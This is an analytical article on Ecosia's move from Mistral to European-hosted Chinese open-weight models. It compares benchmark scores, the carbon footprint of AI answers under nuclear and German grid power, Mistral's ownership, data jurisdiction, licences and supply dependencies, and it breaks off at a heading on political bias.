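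The version that Mistral released on 6 October was a preview. 송 gives the following scores for it and its open-weight rivals on version 4.3.2 of the index. Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights Anthropic keeps to itself, is added for scale:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic | 58 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 44.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 43.6 |
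| GLM 5.3 Flash | Zhipu | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | Alibaba | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | 38.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 9 |

Large 4 therefore ranked eighth among open-weight models, behind seven Chinese ones. But four of those seven were within about 3.5 points of it, and it scored 24 points higher than Mistral's previous best in this table. Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) called it the best model from outside the United States and China. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) placed it close to the large Chinese models and described its running cost as its main weakness.

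Three weeks later Artificial Analysis moved to version 5, and Large 4 fell from 38 points to 25. Eleven other models with published or promised weights also lost 12 to 16 points, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weight models already released, GLM-5.3 and a newer edition of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32. They were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and also behind Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

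Open-weight models are probably weaker at long scientific tasks, which were hardly measured before version 5. Their developers may also have tuned them to public test questions, which count for less in version 5. That can't fully explain the results, because Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is a private test.

The change had little effect on the gap between Mistral and Zhipu. The preview of Large 4 was about six points behind GLM-5.3 before the change and seven behind afterwards. The finished model, which Mistral had trained for three more weeks, scored 26 and ranked tenth among the 23 models in Artificial Analysis's comparison, according to Maier. It was still six points behind GLM-5.3.

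By December the index had reached version 5.0.2, and newer Chinese models were well ahead of Mistral's Large 4. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives 47 points to the model of that name, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in December without its weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 in late October, when its weights were also unpublished. Ecosia cannot get either model from a European host until the developers publish the weights. Once they do, Large 4 will be about 20 points behind the best open-weight model, and Mistral's lag will start to grow again.

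Large 4 is also less open than Small 4. Maier points out that its licence allows companies to download and use it, but a company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement with Mistral. The hosts behind Melious would therefore need an agreement before adding it, which they wouldn't for an Apache-licensed model.

### Mistral's own tests and Lample's reply

Mistral claims that Large 4 is "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported much the same claim when the weights came out. The claim doesn't cover Chinese models. It is doubtful even for US models, because the preview only tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open on version 5 of the index.

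Mistral has better evidence on coding. It ran a blind comparison with Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters. Professional raters gave each model's code a mark from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it:

- Claude Opus 5: 4.22
- Mistral Large 4 (preview): 3.74
- GLM-5.3: 3.60
- Kimi K3: 3.59
- GLM-5.2: 3.40

The lead over GLM-5.3 is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Surge AI's raters compared the finished model's answers side by side with those of other models. Mistral reported that they preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 in 64 percent of cases each, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56 percent, and to Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22 percent. Mistral organised and published both comparisons itself, although blind rating removes one source of bias. Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents gives a similar result. Large 4 scores 48 percent, which Mistral calls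 "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, and it used 47 percent fewer tokens per task.

Another of Mistral's coding results is less certain. Mistral ranks Large 4 first among open-weight models on FrontierCode, with 19.7 percent against 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own software and reported 28 percent for the newer edition of the DeepSeek model. The ranking may therefore depend on the edition tested and the testing method.

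Mistral had more or less caught up with the Chinese open-weight models on coding by the end of October. This matters to software companies, but coding ability has little bearing on whether a chatbot can explain a tax rule in German from four web pages.

Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, had answered the critics at the press conference on 5 October. According to 송's report, he said that good models take time to build and that "we believe we are growing exponentially". He also stressed that Mistral gives customers the weights of its large and small models and works with them to adapt the models.

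In the remarks 송 quotes, Lample did not dispute that Mistral had been behind. His argument was about how fast it was improving. Mistral's scores partly support him, rising from 9 to 14 to 38.4 on a single version of the index. But three models are too few to establish exponential growth, and the jump to Large 4 is partly due to its size.

His advice to try the new model would not have helped Ecosia much. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, so a typical request would cost about four times as much as with Small 4. Mistral plans to build smaller, specialised models based on Large 4. A new Small model with some of Large 4's abilities would be a better answer to Kroll.

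### Tests closer to a search engine's work

Before October, the Intelligence Index included a test of reasoning over long documents, AA-LCR, which is nearer to Ecosia's use than anything with much weight in version 5. Artificial Analysis dropped it in that version. The outlet Dataconomy preserved the results from April 2026, along with those of a test of how well models follow instructions, in Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 3.2*, Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* and Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)*:

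| Model | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Small 3.2 | 17.3% | 33.5% |
| Small 4, answering directly | 21.3% | 32.8% |
| Small 4, with reasoning | 44.7% | 48.2% |

Without reasoning, Small 4 was hardly better than its predecessor, and it followed instructions slightly worse. With reasoning, it did more than twice as well on long documents. Ecosia has not disclosed which mode its chatbot used, but it offers a separate Think Longer Mode, so ordinary questions were probably answered without reasoning. If so, users were getting much less from Small 4 than its 27 points suggest, because without reasoning it scored only 18.6 on the whole index.

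GLM-5.2 scored 71 percent on the long-document test in June, and its predecessor GLM-5.1 scored about 62. Artificial Analysis may have revised the test slightly in between, but a 26-point lead over Small 4's best score is too large for that to explain. The Chinese models were clearly ahead by the summer on the kind of work Ecosia needs.

That advantage is likely to be smaller in a search engine like Ecosia, where a model has to answer at once, in two or three paragraphs and from a few short passages. GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 tokens per task on the index, which would take too long for any search engine's users. The comparison is also partly between a large model and a small one, since GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, six times as many as Small 4.

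There is even less evidence on how well the models handle different languages. Artificial Analysis tests multilingual ability separately from the index, partly with Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions in several languages. A model can do well on those and still summarise a French article badly. Mistral says that a significant share of Large 4's training data was multilingual and that the data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. This could give Mistral an advantage with Ecosia's users, but it doesn't show how well the model performs in those languages, and Ecosia never used Large 4.

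Artificial Analysis has also launched a Search Index, but it compares companies that sell web search to software developers and uses the same AI agent in every run, so it can't show how Mistral's models compare with Qwen or GLM. A useful test would give each model the same real questions in German, French and English, the same web pages and the same few seconds to answer, then have people check every statement in the answers against those pages. Ecosia may well have results of this kind from its own evaluations, but it has not published any.

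## Nuclear power and the carbon cost of an AI answer

*Nous sommes déçus de Mistral* (Olcina, 2026) reports that Kroll objected on environmental grounds to the French nuclear power that supplies Mistral's servers. 杨 reported only a doubt about Ecosia's environmental goals. Both writers paraphrase Kroll here but quote him directly elsewhere, so his exact reasoning is unclear.

French journalists replied by pointing to Germany's power stations. Cadot wrote that it took nerve to raise the subject given the state of Germany's energy mix. Olcina noted that Germany has long opposed nuclear power and prefers to rely on renewable energy and coal. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that he was sorry if nuclear power was "a real sticking point".

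The reply is correct about carbon, but carbon is only one of the reasons people object to nuclear power.

### Carbon and the other objections

Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2 equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. A direct figure counts only what power stations emit while running. A life-cycle figure also includes emissions from activities such as mining fuel and building the plants.

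France's electricity had a direct carbon intensity of 19.6 g per kWh in 2025 and a life-cycle intensity of 29.0 g, according to *BE 2025*, the annual review by the French grid operator RTE. Icha and Lauf (2026), in *Entwicklung der spezifischen Treibhausgas-Emissionen des deutschen Strommix*, estimate 352 g direct and 406 g with upstream emissions for Germany. German electricity therefore emits roughly 14 times as much on the life-cycle measure, though this slightly exaggerates the gap because the German figures are per kWh delivered to consumers and the French ones are per kWh generated.

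Coal explains much of the difference. It still supplied 20 percent of Germany's electricity in 2025, according to the European chapter of RTE's *BE 2025*. RTE gives coal a life-cycle intensity of 941 g, compared with 43 g for solar panels, 16 g for onshore wind and 7 g for nuclear power. If Ecosia's environmental goals concern only the climate, French nuclear power fits them very well.

People also oppose nuclear power because of its radioactive waste, the risk of accidents and the mining of uranium. France has yet to open a permanent repository for its most dangerous waste. A company can consistently refuse nuclear electricity on these grounds while accepting that it emits little carbon, and Cadot's comparison doesn't address that position. Reliability is another concern. Icha and Lauf attribute the rise in Germany's carbon intensity in 2022 partly to its nuclear exit and partly to drought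 and maintenance at French reactors, which led Germany to export more power to France.

Mistral also has business ties to the nuclear industry. The French utility EDF announced a partnership in which Mistral's technology will help staff search the technical records of France's nuclear plants, but will not be used in the plants' control systems. Kroll's reported complaint was only about the power supply.

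Ecosia's move to Melious does not avoid nuclear power. Melious lists hosts in France and Sweden, which both have reactors, and in Finland, where nuclear power supplies about 40 percent of the electricity. A server in Germany gets some nuclear power too, because France was Germany's largest source of imported electricity in 2025, according to Electricity Maps' *Germany Electricity Grid*.

Ecosia could ask Melious to avoid particular countries, but according to Melious's public documentation, country filters are an internal function that customers cannot yet set themselves. The "eco" setting might even increase Ecosia's use of nuclear power, because it favours hosts on low-carbon grids such as France's.

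The French reply has a similar weakness. It compares France with Germany because Ecosia is German, but only two of Melious's hosts are in Germany. Emissions depend on where the servers are, and Ecosia has not published which hosts answer its users' questions.

### Calculating the emissions of one answer

The emissions of an answer follow from a short formula:

emissions = energy used × carbon intensity

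Melious promises its customers the figures for this calculation with every response, and its *Environmental impact* explains how it obtains them. Melious multiplies the number of tokens by the energy the model uses per token at its host, then by the host's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.18 means that cooling and other overheads add 18 percent. Melious then multiplies the result by the average carbon intensity of the host's national grid in that hour.

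Melious calls the results estimates. Energy per token varies with how many requests a server processes together, and a national average can differ from the supply at a particular data centre. The figures also exclude model training, hardware manufacturing and the network that carries the request.

A sample response in Melious' *Run any model. Keep your data in Europe* gives 0.00057 kWh and 0.33 g of CO2 for a short question to DeepSeek V3.2, answered in the Netherlands. That much energy would run a 10-watt lamp for about three and a half minutes. Dividing the emissions by the energy gives the carbon intensity:

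0.33 g / 0.00057 kWh ≈ 579 g per kWh

A figure of 579 g is far too high for a typical hour in the Netherlands, where wind and solar power overtook fossil fuels in 2025, according to Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026*. RTE's life-cycle figure for an efficient gas plant is 389 g. Even if fossil fuels supplied every kilowatt-hour in the country, about a third would have to come from coal for the average to reach 579 g.

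Another Melious sample is further off. It gives 0.00015 kWh and 0.06 g for an answer from OVHcloud in France, which works out to 400 g per kWh. According to RTE, French electricity did not exceed 58 g per kWh in any hour of 2025. The same sample puts the renewable share of the grid at 85 percent, although wind, sun and water supply only about a quarter of France's electricity over the year. Both samples are almost certainly made-up illustrations of the format, and they are little evidence of how accurate the figures Melious sends to paying customers are.

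The sample's energy figure can still show how much location matters, so the table applies it to more realistic carbon intensities for 2025. The Dutch figure is Electricity Maps' average for power that Germany imported from the Netherlands, so it is neither official nor a true national average.

| Electricity | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions from 0.00057 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, implied by the sample | 579 | 0.33 g |
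| Germany, life-cycle | 406 | 0.23 g |
| Germany, direct | 352 | 0.20 g |
| Netherlands, exports to Germany | 282 | 0.16 g |
| France, life-cycle | 29.0 | 0.017 g |
| France, direct | 19.6 | 0.011 g |

These amounts are small. At 500,000 answers a day, the old figure for AI Overviews, the servers would use about 104,000 kWh a year. On the life-cycle measure, that comes to 42 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in Germany and 3 tonnes in France. The 39-tonne difference is roughly what five people in Germany emit in a year. Ecosia has spent more than €104 million on climate action, so the choice of grid matters more for its credibility than for the climate.

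### Why the size of the model matters

A data center's location determines the carbon intensity of its electricity, and the model largely determines how much electricity each answer uses. Each active parameter requires at least one multiplication and one addition per token, so computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters. The total number of parameters also matters, because all of them must be held in the memory of chips that draw power even when idle.

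Both of Ecosia's Mistral models have fewer active parameters than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model from 2025. Both Chinese models now have newer versions, which may differ in size.

DeepSeek V3.2, the model in Melious's sample, has 37 billion active parameters. If energy rises in proportion to that number, and every model writes an answer of the same length, the sample can be scaled to the other models:

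| Model | Active parameters | Energy | Emissions in France | Emissions in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 6.5 billion | 0.00010 kWh | 0.003 g | 0.04 g |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 billion | 0.00034 kWh | 0.010 g | 0.14 g |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 0.00037 kWh | 0.011 g | 0.15 g |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 0.00049 kWh | 0.014 g | 0.20 g |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 0.00062 kWh | 0.018 g | 0.25 g |

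These are rough life-cycle estimates based on a sample that may be invented, so only the ratios deserve much attention. Switching from Small 4 to GLM-5.2 on the same grid multiplies emissions by about six, moving the same model from France to Germany multiplies them by 14, and doing both multiplies them by about 86. GLM-5.2 in France would still emit less than half as much as Small 4 in Germany.

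The length of an answer can affect emissions as much as the size of the model. Each token the model writes takes more energy than a token it reads, because the server can process many input tokens at once. In the earlier cost example, the model produced almost eight times as many tokens with reasoning as it did when answering directly, so Ecosia's Think Longer Mode may increase emissions more than a change of model would.

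In May, Ecosia had described its new European model as more energy-efficient and as using "far fewer resources than mainstream models", but gave no figures. If the model was Small 4, the claim is plausible in comparison with large models, because Small 4 uses few parameters per token. The claim cannot be checked against GPT-4.1 mini, the model Ecosia had used before, because OpenAI has not published that model's size.

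By October, Ecosia was leaving the supplier of this efficient model partly for environmental reasons. Its objection concerned the power supply, so it is compatible with the model being efficient. But the larger Chinese models probably use several times as much energy per token as Small 4 did. If Ecosia halved its costs, it probably sends most requests to smaller, cheaper models, which would limit the increase in energy use. Upgrading to Mistral Large 4, as Lample advised, would also have raised energy use, because that model has about 50 billion active parameters.

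Atlantico's *Mistral, Ecosia et la souveraineté numérique européenne, une fracture franco-allemande exposée* (2026) made a different criticism, that Ecosia was complaining about nuclear power while moving to Chinese models with an unimpressive carbon record. This is mistaken for the emissions from generating answers, because the models run on European electricity. It has some force for training emissions, which Melious does not count. But those emissions have already happened, and users of an open-weight model worldwide share responsibility for them, so Ecosia's share is probably tiny.

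### Mistral's life-cycle study

Mistral has published more about the environmental footprint of one of its models than most AI companies have. In July 2025 it released a life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2, conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A 400-token answer from Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, caused emissions of 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent and consumed 45 millilitres of water.

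The study also found that impact is roughly proportional to model size, which supports the scaling in the table above. Large 2 had 123 billion parameters and used all of them for each token. If impact scales this way, a 400-token answer from Small 4 would cause about 0.06 g of CO₂e emissions.

That is still about 20 times the French figure for Small 4 in the table. An answer would have to use about 0.04 kWh, some 70 times the energy in Melious's sample, to emit 1.14 g from French electricity alone. A large part of Mistral's figure therefore probably came from manufacturing the hardware or from servers on more carbon-intensive grids than France's. The study covers a model that was already old when Ecosia became a chat customer, so it can't show how clean Mistral's service was in the summer of 2026.

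In August 2025, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours and 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. The energy figure is a little under half that of Melious's sample. The emissions figure is hard to compare with the other two because Google subtracted the clean electricity it had bought elsewhere on the grid.

### Ecosia's renewable energy

In its May post, Ecosia wrote that it was "still producing more renewable energy than we need to run our AI". This claim compares the electricity its AI uses with the output of the solar plants Ecosia has invested in for years. It does not mean that the plants supply the servers. The plants feed the public grid, and OVHcloud's computers in Roubaix or Nebius's in Helsinki use whatever electricity the local grid supplies at that moment.

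Suppose Ecosia's AI uses 104,000 kWh a year, or about 12 kWh every hour, day and night, and its solar plants generate 120,000 kWh. Over the year, the plants generate about 15 percent more electricity than the AI uses. But they generate nothing at night, when the servers run on grid electricity from wind, gas, coal or nuclear power.

The solar plants can still benefit the climate. If their output replaced gas, each kilowatt-hour would save about 346 g of emissions on RTE's figures, or roughly 42 tonnes a year in this example. That would only just offset the AI's emissions if the servers were in Germany, but would leave a net saving of 38 tonnes if they were in France. A surplus in kilowatt-hours therefore reduces net emissions far more when the models run on a low-carbon grid, including a nuclear one. The calculation assumes that the solar plants would not have existed without Ecosia's money.

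The German research institute Öko-Institut takes a stricter view in *Climate Divide Data Centers*, which holds that the decisive factor is the emissions of the electricity that physically reaches data centres through the grid. By that standard, Ecosia's solar plants contribute usefully to the energy supply but don't reduce the footprint of an answer. Ecosia has raised the option of running models on its own servers beside its plants. The plants could then power the servers directly during the day, but the servers would need batteries or another source of power at night.

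Ecosia does not appear to have published the emissions of its AI before and after the switch. AtmoGreen Studio's *Ecosia quitte Mistral pour des modèles à poids ouverts hébergés en Europe* noted on 10 October that no data on the energy use or emissions of the different models supported the nuclear argument. Ecosia could now calculate its emissions since the switch quite easily by adding up the carbon figures in Melious's responses. To calculate its earlier emissions, it would need to know how much energy its requests used at Mistral and where the servers that handled them were located.

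## Which dependencies the switch removed and which it added

Kroll said Mistral was not truly sovereign because it relied on money from international investors. According to 杨, Ecosia also doubted that Mistral could stay neutral. Whether Ecosia gained independence by leaving depends on what digital sovereignty requires. Bernhard Rohleder of the German industry association Bitkom said a country is digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide for itself where to buy the rest (Kaufmann, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, 2026).

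With revenue of €43 million a year, Ecosia can't develop chips or train large models, so its independence mostly means being able to choose and leave its suppliers. For each thing Ecosia needs to produce an AI answer, it matters who could cut off the supply or read users' questions, and how quickly Ecosia could find a replacement.

### Six layers of dependence

The table compares Ecosia's three main suppliers across six layers of dependence. The periods overlap somewhat because OpenAI remained the backup after May and Mistral probably still handled some traffic in November.

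| Layer | OpenAI (until May 2026) | Mistral (May to October) | Melious (since October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the supplier | American | French, with about a third of the capital from outside Europe | German start-up that uses nine hosts |
| Law governing the data | EU and US law | EU law; US law for the OpenAI backup | EU law; US law might reach some hosts |
| Location of servers | Not published | Europe or the US, at the customer's choice since August | Europe, according to Melious |
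| Control of the weights | OpenAI alone | Anyone may run the models Ecosia used | Anyone may run them, within the licence |
| Source of future models | OpenAI | Mistral | Mainly Chinese developers, with others available |
| Chips | Mostly Nvidia | Nvidia | Probably mostly Nvidia |

The chatbot's larger gain in independence came in May, when Ecosia replaced a closed American model with one that any host could run. The October switch mainly changed who owns the supplier and who makes the next models.

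### Who owns Mistral

Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round on 8 September 2026, four weeks before Kroll's interview appeared. The round valued the company at €21.3 billion, as Journal du Net reported in *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026). That valuation includes the new money, so the investors received about 14 percent of the company (3 / 21.3). Europeans supplied half of the money, so investors from elsewhere bought about 7 percent.

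Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 23 participants. Microsoft is not among them, although it is already a shareholder, according to Mealha (2026), in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*. The main investors are:

| Investor | Home | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, maker of chip-printing machines | Netherlands | Led the 2025 round and then held about 11 percent; invested again in 2026 |
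| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Led the 2026 round |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | European Union | Co-led the 2026 round |
| PSG Equity | United States | Co-led the 2026 round |
| Nvidia | United States | Invested again in 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed | United States | Earlier venture investors; invested again in 2026 |
| Bpifrance, the public investment bank | France | Earlier investor; invested again in 2026 |
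| Microsoft | United States | Earlier investor; not in the 2026 round |

Few of the stakes have a published size. ASML paid €1.3 billion for its 11 percent (ASML, 2025). The September round would have diluted that stake to about 9.5 percent, not counting the shares ASML bought in that round. Samsung was reportedly discussing an investment of around €1 billion (Telecompaper, *Mistral raises record EUR 3 bln in Samsung-led funding round*). That would buy a little under 5 percent.

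After the round, Europeans held two thirds of Mistral's capital and three quarters of the votes on its board, Journal du Net reported. The two figures can differ because founders often keep shares with extra votes, which give them more control over decisions than their portion of the profits would suggest. For example, if founders hold 30 of a company's 100 shares with three votes each, and the other shares carry one vote each, the founders have 90 votes and the other owners have 70.

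Mistral said in September 2025 that its founders together kept majority control, according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. Mistral did not repeat this in its 2026 announcement, so the founders may have lost their majority since. ASML's investment gave it a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, but ASML described the role as advisory.

### Whether foreign money makes Mistral less sovereign

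Kroll is right that Mistral relies on foreign money, which made up half of its September round. Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres, according to Mealha, and aims for revenue of about €1 billion in 2026, so it will probably need outside money again. An investor with few votes can still have influence if the company needs it to invest again.

Foreign shareholders might also be able to block some decisions. Company rules often require a two-thirds majority for steps such as a merger, so a third of the votes can block them. Non-European investors hold about a third of Mistral's capital, but to block such a step they would need votes in proportion to their shares and would have to act together. Individual investors may also have vetoes, which private companies usually set out in an unpublished shareholders' agreement.

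Mistral's dependence on Microsoft may matter more than any of these shareholdings. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. That is more than Mistral expects to earn from all its customers this year. A buyer of that size could probably put pressure on Mistral even without a vote on its board.

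Europeans hold a clear majority of both Mistral's capital and its board votes, according to the available figures, so none of this amounts to foreign control. The September round also brought in more public European money through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up to keep large technology companies from having to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Luxembourg also joined as a new investor.

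The same objection applied in May. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz had already invested in Mistral's 2025 round when Ecosia moved its chatbot to Mistral and advertised the European provider. Samsung and the American investment company BlackRock were new investors in September, but Mistral already had investors from outside Europe.

Ecosia's new supply chain would not fully pass Kroll's test either. Melious is seeking money from investors. One of its hosts, Nebius, trades on Nasdaq in New York and took money from Nvidia in 2024. Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI are further from European ownership than Mistral is. A developer's owners have little power over a model once someone else hosts it, but this applies to Mistral Small 4 as well as the Chinese models, and Ecosia could have run Mistral Small 4 at another host.

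### Which law applies to users' questions

Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company within US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. The Act clearly applied to OpenAI. According to Melious' *About Us*, many supposedly European AI services are also exposed to it because they run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud.

Mistral is harder to classify because it is a French company with its own data centres but has offices in New York and California, so an American court might claim jurisdiction over some of its data. Ecosia reduced this risk with its zero data retention setting, because Mistral could not hand over questions it had not kept.

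Melious promises European jurisdiction with "No foreign government access. No loopholes." That promise is too strong for a network of nine separate companies, at least one of which also does business in the United States. Melious also describes its service as end-to-end encrypted. Encryption can protect a question on its way to the host, but the machine running the model must decrypt the question to process it.

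The switch probably reduces Ecosia's exposure to American law a little, especially if Ecosia no longer needs OpenAI as a backup. But it also adds companies that Ecosia has to trust. A user's question now passes through Melious to one of several hosts, and a security failure at either company could expose it.

### What a published weight file guarantees

A host that runs an open-weight model copies the developer's file to its own storage and then needs no connection to the developer. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen in a Finnish data centre, and it doesn't receive the questions people send to that copy.

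Some developers publish code along with the weights, and code can open a network connection, so a careful host inspects it or uses its own. The weights also keep any political slant from training, wherever the host runs them.

Closed models offer no such protection. According to Kaufmann, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that, on the orders of the US government, it would deny all foreign users access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could carry out the order because it controlled access to the weights. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model would not affect copies that European hosts had already downloaded.

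The guarantee is worth less to Ecosia for larger models. If Melious's hosts dropped a model because few customers wanted it, Ecosia could rent servers and run the model on them. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one large AI chip, while Qwen3 235B takes up about 470 gigabytes and needs several. A small company may not be able to afford to run the largest models, even though it has the right to.

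### The licences

A developer can attach conditions to a published file. Terms differ between the three Chinese families:

- Qwen: Alibaba released Qwen3 235B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and hosting. The licence describes its permissions as perpetual and irrevocable.
- GLM: Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, a short text that allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the copies.
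- Kimi: Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

Ecosia is well below both of Moonshot AI's limits. It has 20 million users, and in October it reported one month's income of about €4.0 million (roughly $4.7 million) on its home page.

Each release has its own licence, so these terms don't automatically apply to newer models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Melious and its hosts have to check the terms of every new version before they offer it. A Chinese developer could also restrict commercial hosting of its next model, as Mistral did with Large 4.

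### Who will supply the next models

Publishing one model's weights does not commit a developer to publishing the next model's. Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI publish weights because it suits them at present, and no contract with Ecosia obliges them to continue. Some Chinese developers already withhold the weights of their newest models, at least for a time, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3 and MiniMax did with M4.

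Governments could also cut off the supply of new models. The US order in June applied to closed models, but it came with little warning and covered every foreign user. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, Ecosia could keep using the weights its hosts already had but would get no newer models. A European government could also bar Chinese models from public offices, where Ecosia is trying to win users.

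The damage to Ecosia would build up slowly, as its ageing model fell behind competitors' models in reasoning and following instructions. The model could still summarise today's news, because Ecosia's AI answers draw on current web pages. Ecosia could switch to open-weight models from Mistral or from American companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia, probably with some loss of quality at first.

Ecosia no longer relies on one developer for the chatbot's next model, since Melious lists more than 60 open-weight models. That protects Ecosia if one company stops publishing models, but it offers less protection against a decision by the Chinese government, which could affect Qwen, GLM and Kimi at once.

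### Chinese models at Mistral

On 11 August, eight weeks before the interview, Mistral announced that its platform would host open-weight models from other developers, starting with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It promised to run them on the same infrastructure as its own models, with the same regional controls and service commitments. The announcement made the choice between a European and a Chinese option much less clear-cut.

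The announcement also gave customers a choice between having their requests processed in Europe or in the United States. Both options allow "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" (other companies that handle data on Mistral's behalf), which may take place elsewhere. A customer who chooses Europe therefore gets a strong commitment that the model will run there, but some of the associated data may still leave the region.

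Mistral plans to have up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. To help finance this, it wants large companies to make multi-year commitments in return for "European Compute Units", which they can spend on its computing services. The heads of ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the travel technology company Amadeus endorsed the announcement. Such a commitment assures a customer of capacity but makes leaving harder. Ecosia instead chose a router that lets it change models and hosts from one request to the next.

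Since August, companies have been able to buy a Chinese model from Mistral in France, and Melious in Germany offers models made by Mistral. Companies can now choose a model's country of origin separately from its host's country. Mistral evidently agrees with Kroll that a Chinese model on European servers can be part of a sovereign service, since it advertised GLM-5.2 as part of one.

This weakens both the French criticism that Ecosia abandoned Europe for China and Kroll's case. Ecosia's users would have been about as independent of Zhipu using GLM-5.2 through Mistral as they are using it through Melious. Melious added a wider choice of models and hosts, and it has fewer foreign investors than Mistral so far.

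### Chips

Ecosia depends on American hardware with either supplier. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia processors, and its agreement with Microsoft involves thousands more of them, according to Mealha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company planned in the long term to rely fully on computing capacity it builds itself. Mistral would then no longer depend on other companies' data centres, but it would still have to buy the chips.

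Melious's general pages do not list the chips its hosts use. European hosts mostly rent out Nvidia processors, so the switch probably did not change Ecosia's dependence on Nvidia. If Washington restricted exports, chips already in data centres would keep working, much as a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer decides. But hosts would struggle to expand or replace broken machines, and prices would probably rise.

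Europe has some power at this layer because ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. That may help the European Union in a trade dispute, but it gives Ecosia no choice of chip supplier.

### Google, Microsoft and the European index

After the October switch, Ecosia's ordinary search results still came largely from Microsoft and Google. Its home page linked that month to an explanation of how its search partners Bing, Google and EUSP rank their results. In May, Fi Projekt had recommended Ecosia's new chatbot to readers who were boycotting large technology companies.

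Ecosia's dependence on Google and Microsoft is far more serious than any in the chatbot. They supply its search results and the advertisements that earn most of its income. Ecosia would still have a working search engine if it lost Melious, but losing both American partners would leave it with few results to show in most countries and little money to pay for alternatives.

In December 2025, Ecosia asked 147 German federal and state ministries about their software, and only 24 percent of those that answered used a European search engine. heise online's article *Survey* noted that Ecosia had an interest in the result and objected that a ministry that switched to Ecosia would still depend on American companies, because Ecosia gets its search results from them.

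Staan, the searchable index of web pages that Ecosia is building with Qwant, is meant to solve this. EUSP, the joint venture that operates it, started supplying results to users in France in August 2025. It planned to answer half of all French queries by the end of that year and, according to a TechCrunch report that heise online cited, a third of German ones.

Staan missed the German target. In early 2026 it still covered only French-language content, according to heise online's *Search engine initiative aims to build EU search*. It had reached Germany by September, but Ecosia has not published the share of queries that Staan answers there.

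EUSP has also asked the governments of all 27 EU countries to support national indexes. It estimates that Google and Bing answer 96 percent of European searches and the Russian company Yandex another 3.5 percent. EUSP's chief executive, Wolfgang Oels, put the cost of a European search engine at around €50 million, which is about a year of Ecosia's income and a sixtieth of what Mistral raised in September.

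The estimate may be optimistic. According to heise online, two earlier public programmes, Quaero and Theseus, cost about €400 million together and produced patents and publications but no marketable index. EUSP, by contrast, has a working index and two search engines that use it. As a part-owner, Ecosia also has a kind of control over Staan that it doesn't have over any of its language models, which are all developed by other companies.

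## How the models answer politically sensitive questions

Running a Chinese model on European servers prevents its developer from seeing users' questions, but it does not change how the developer trained the model to answer.

### How political positions get into a model

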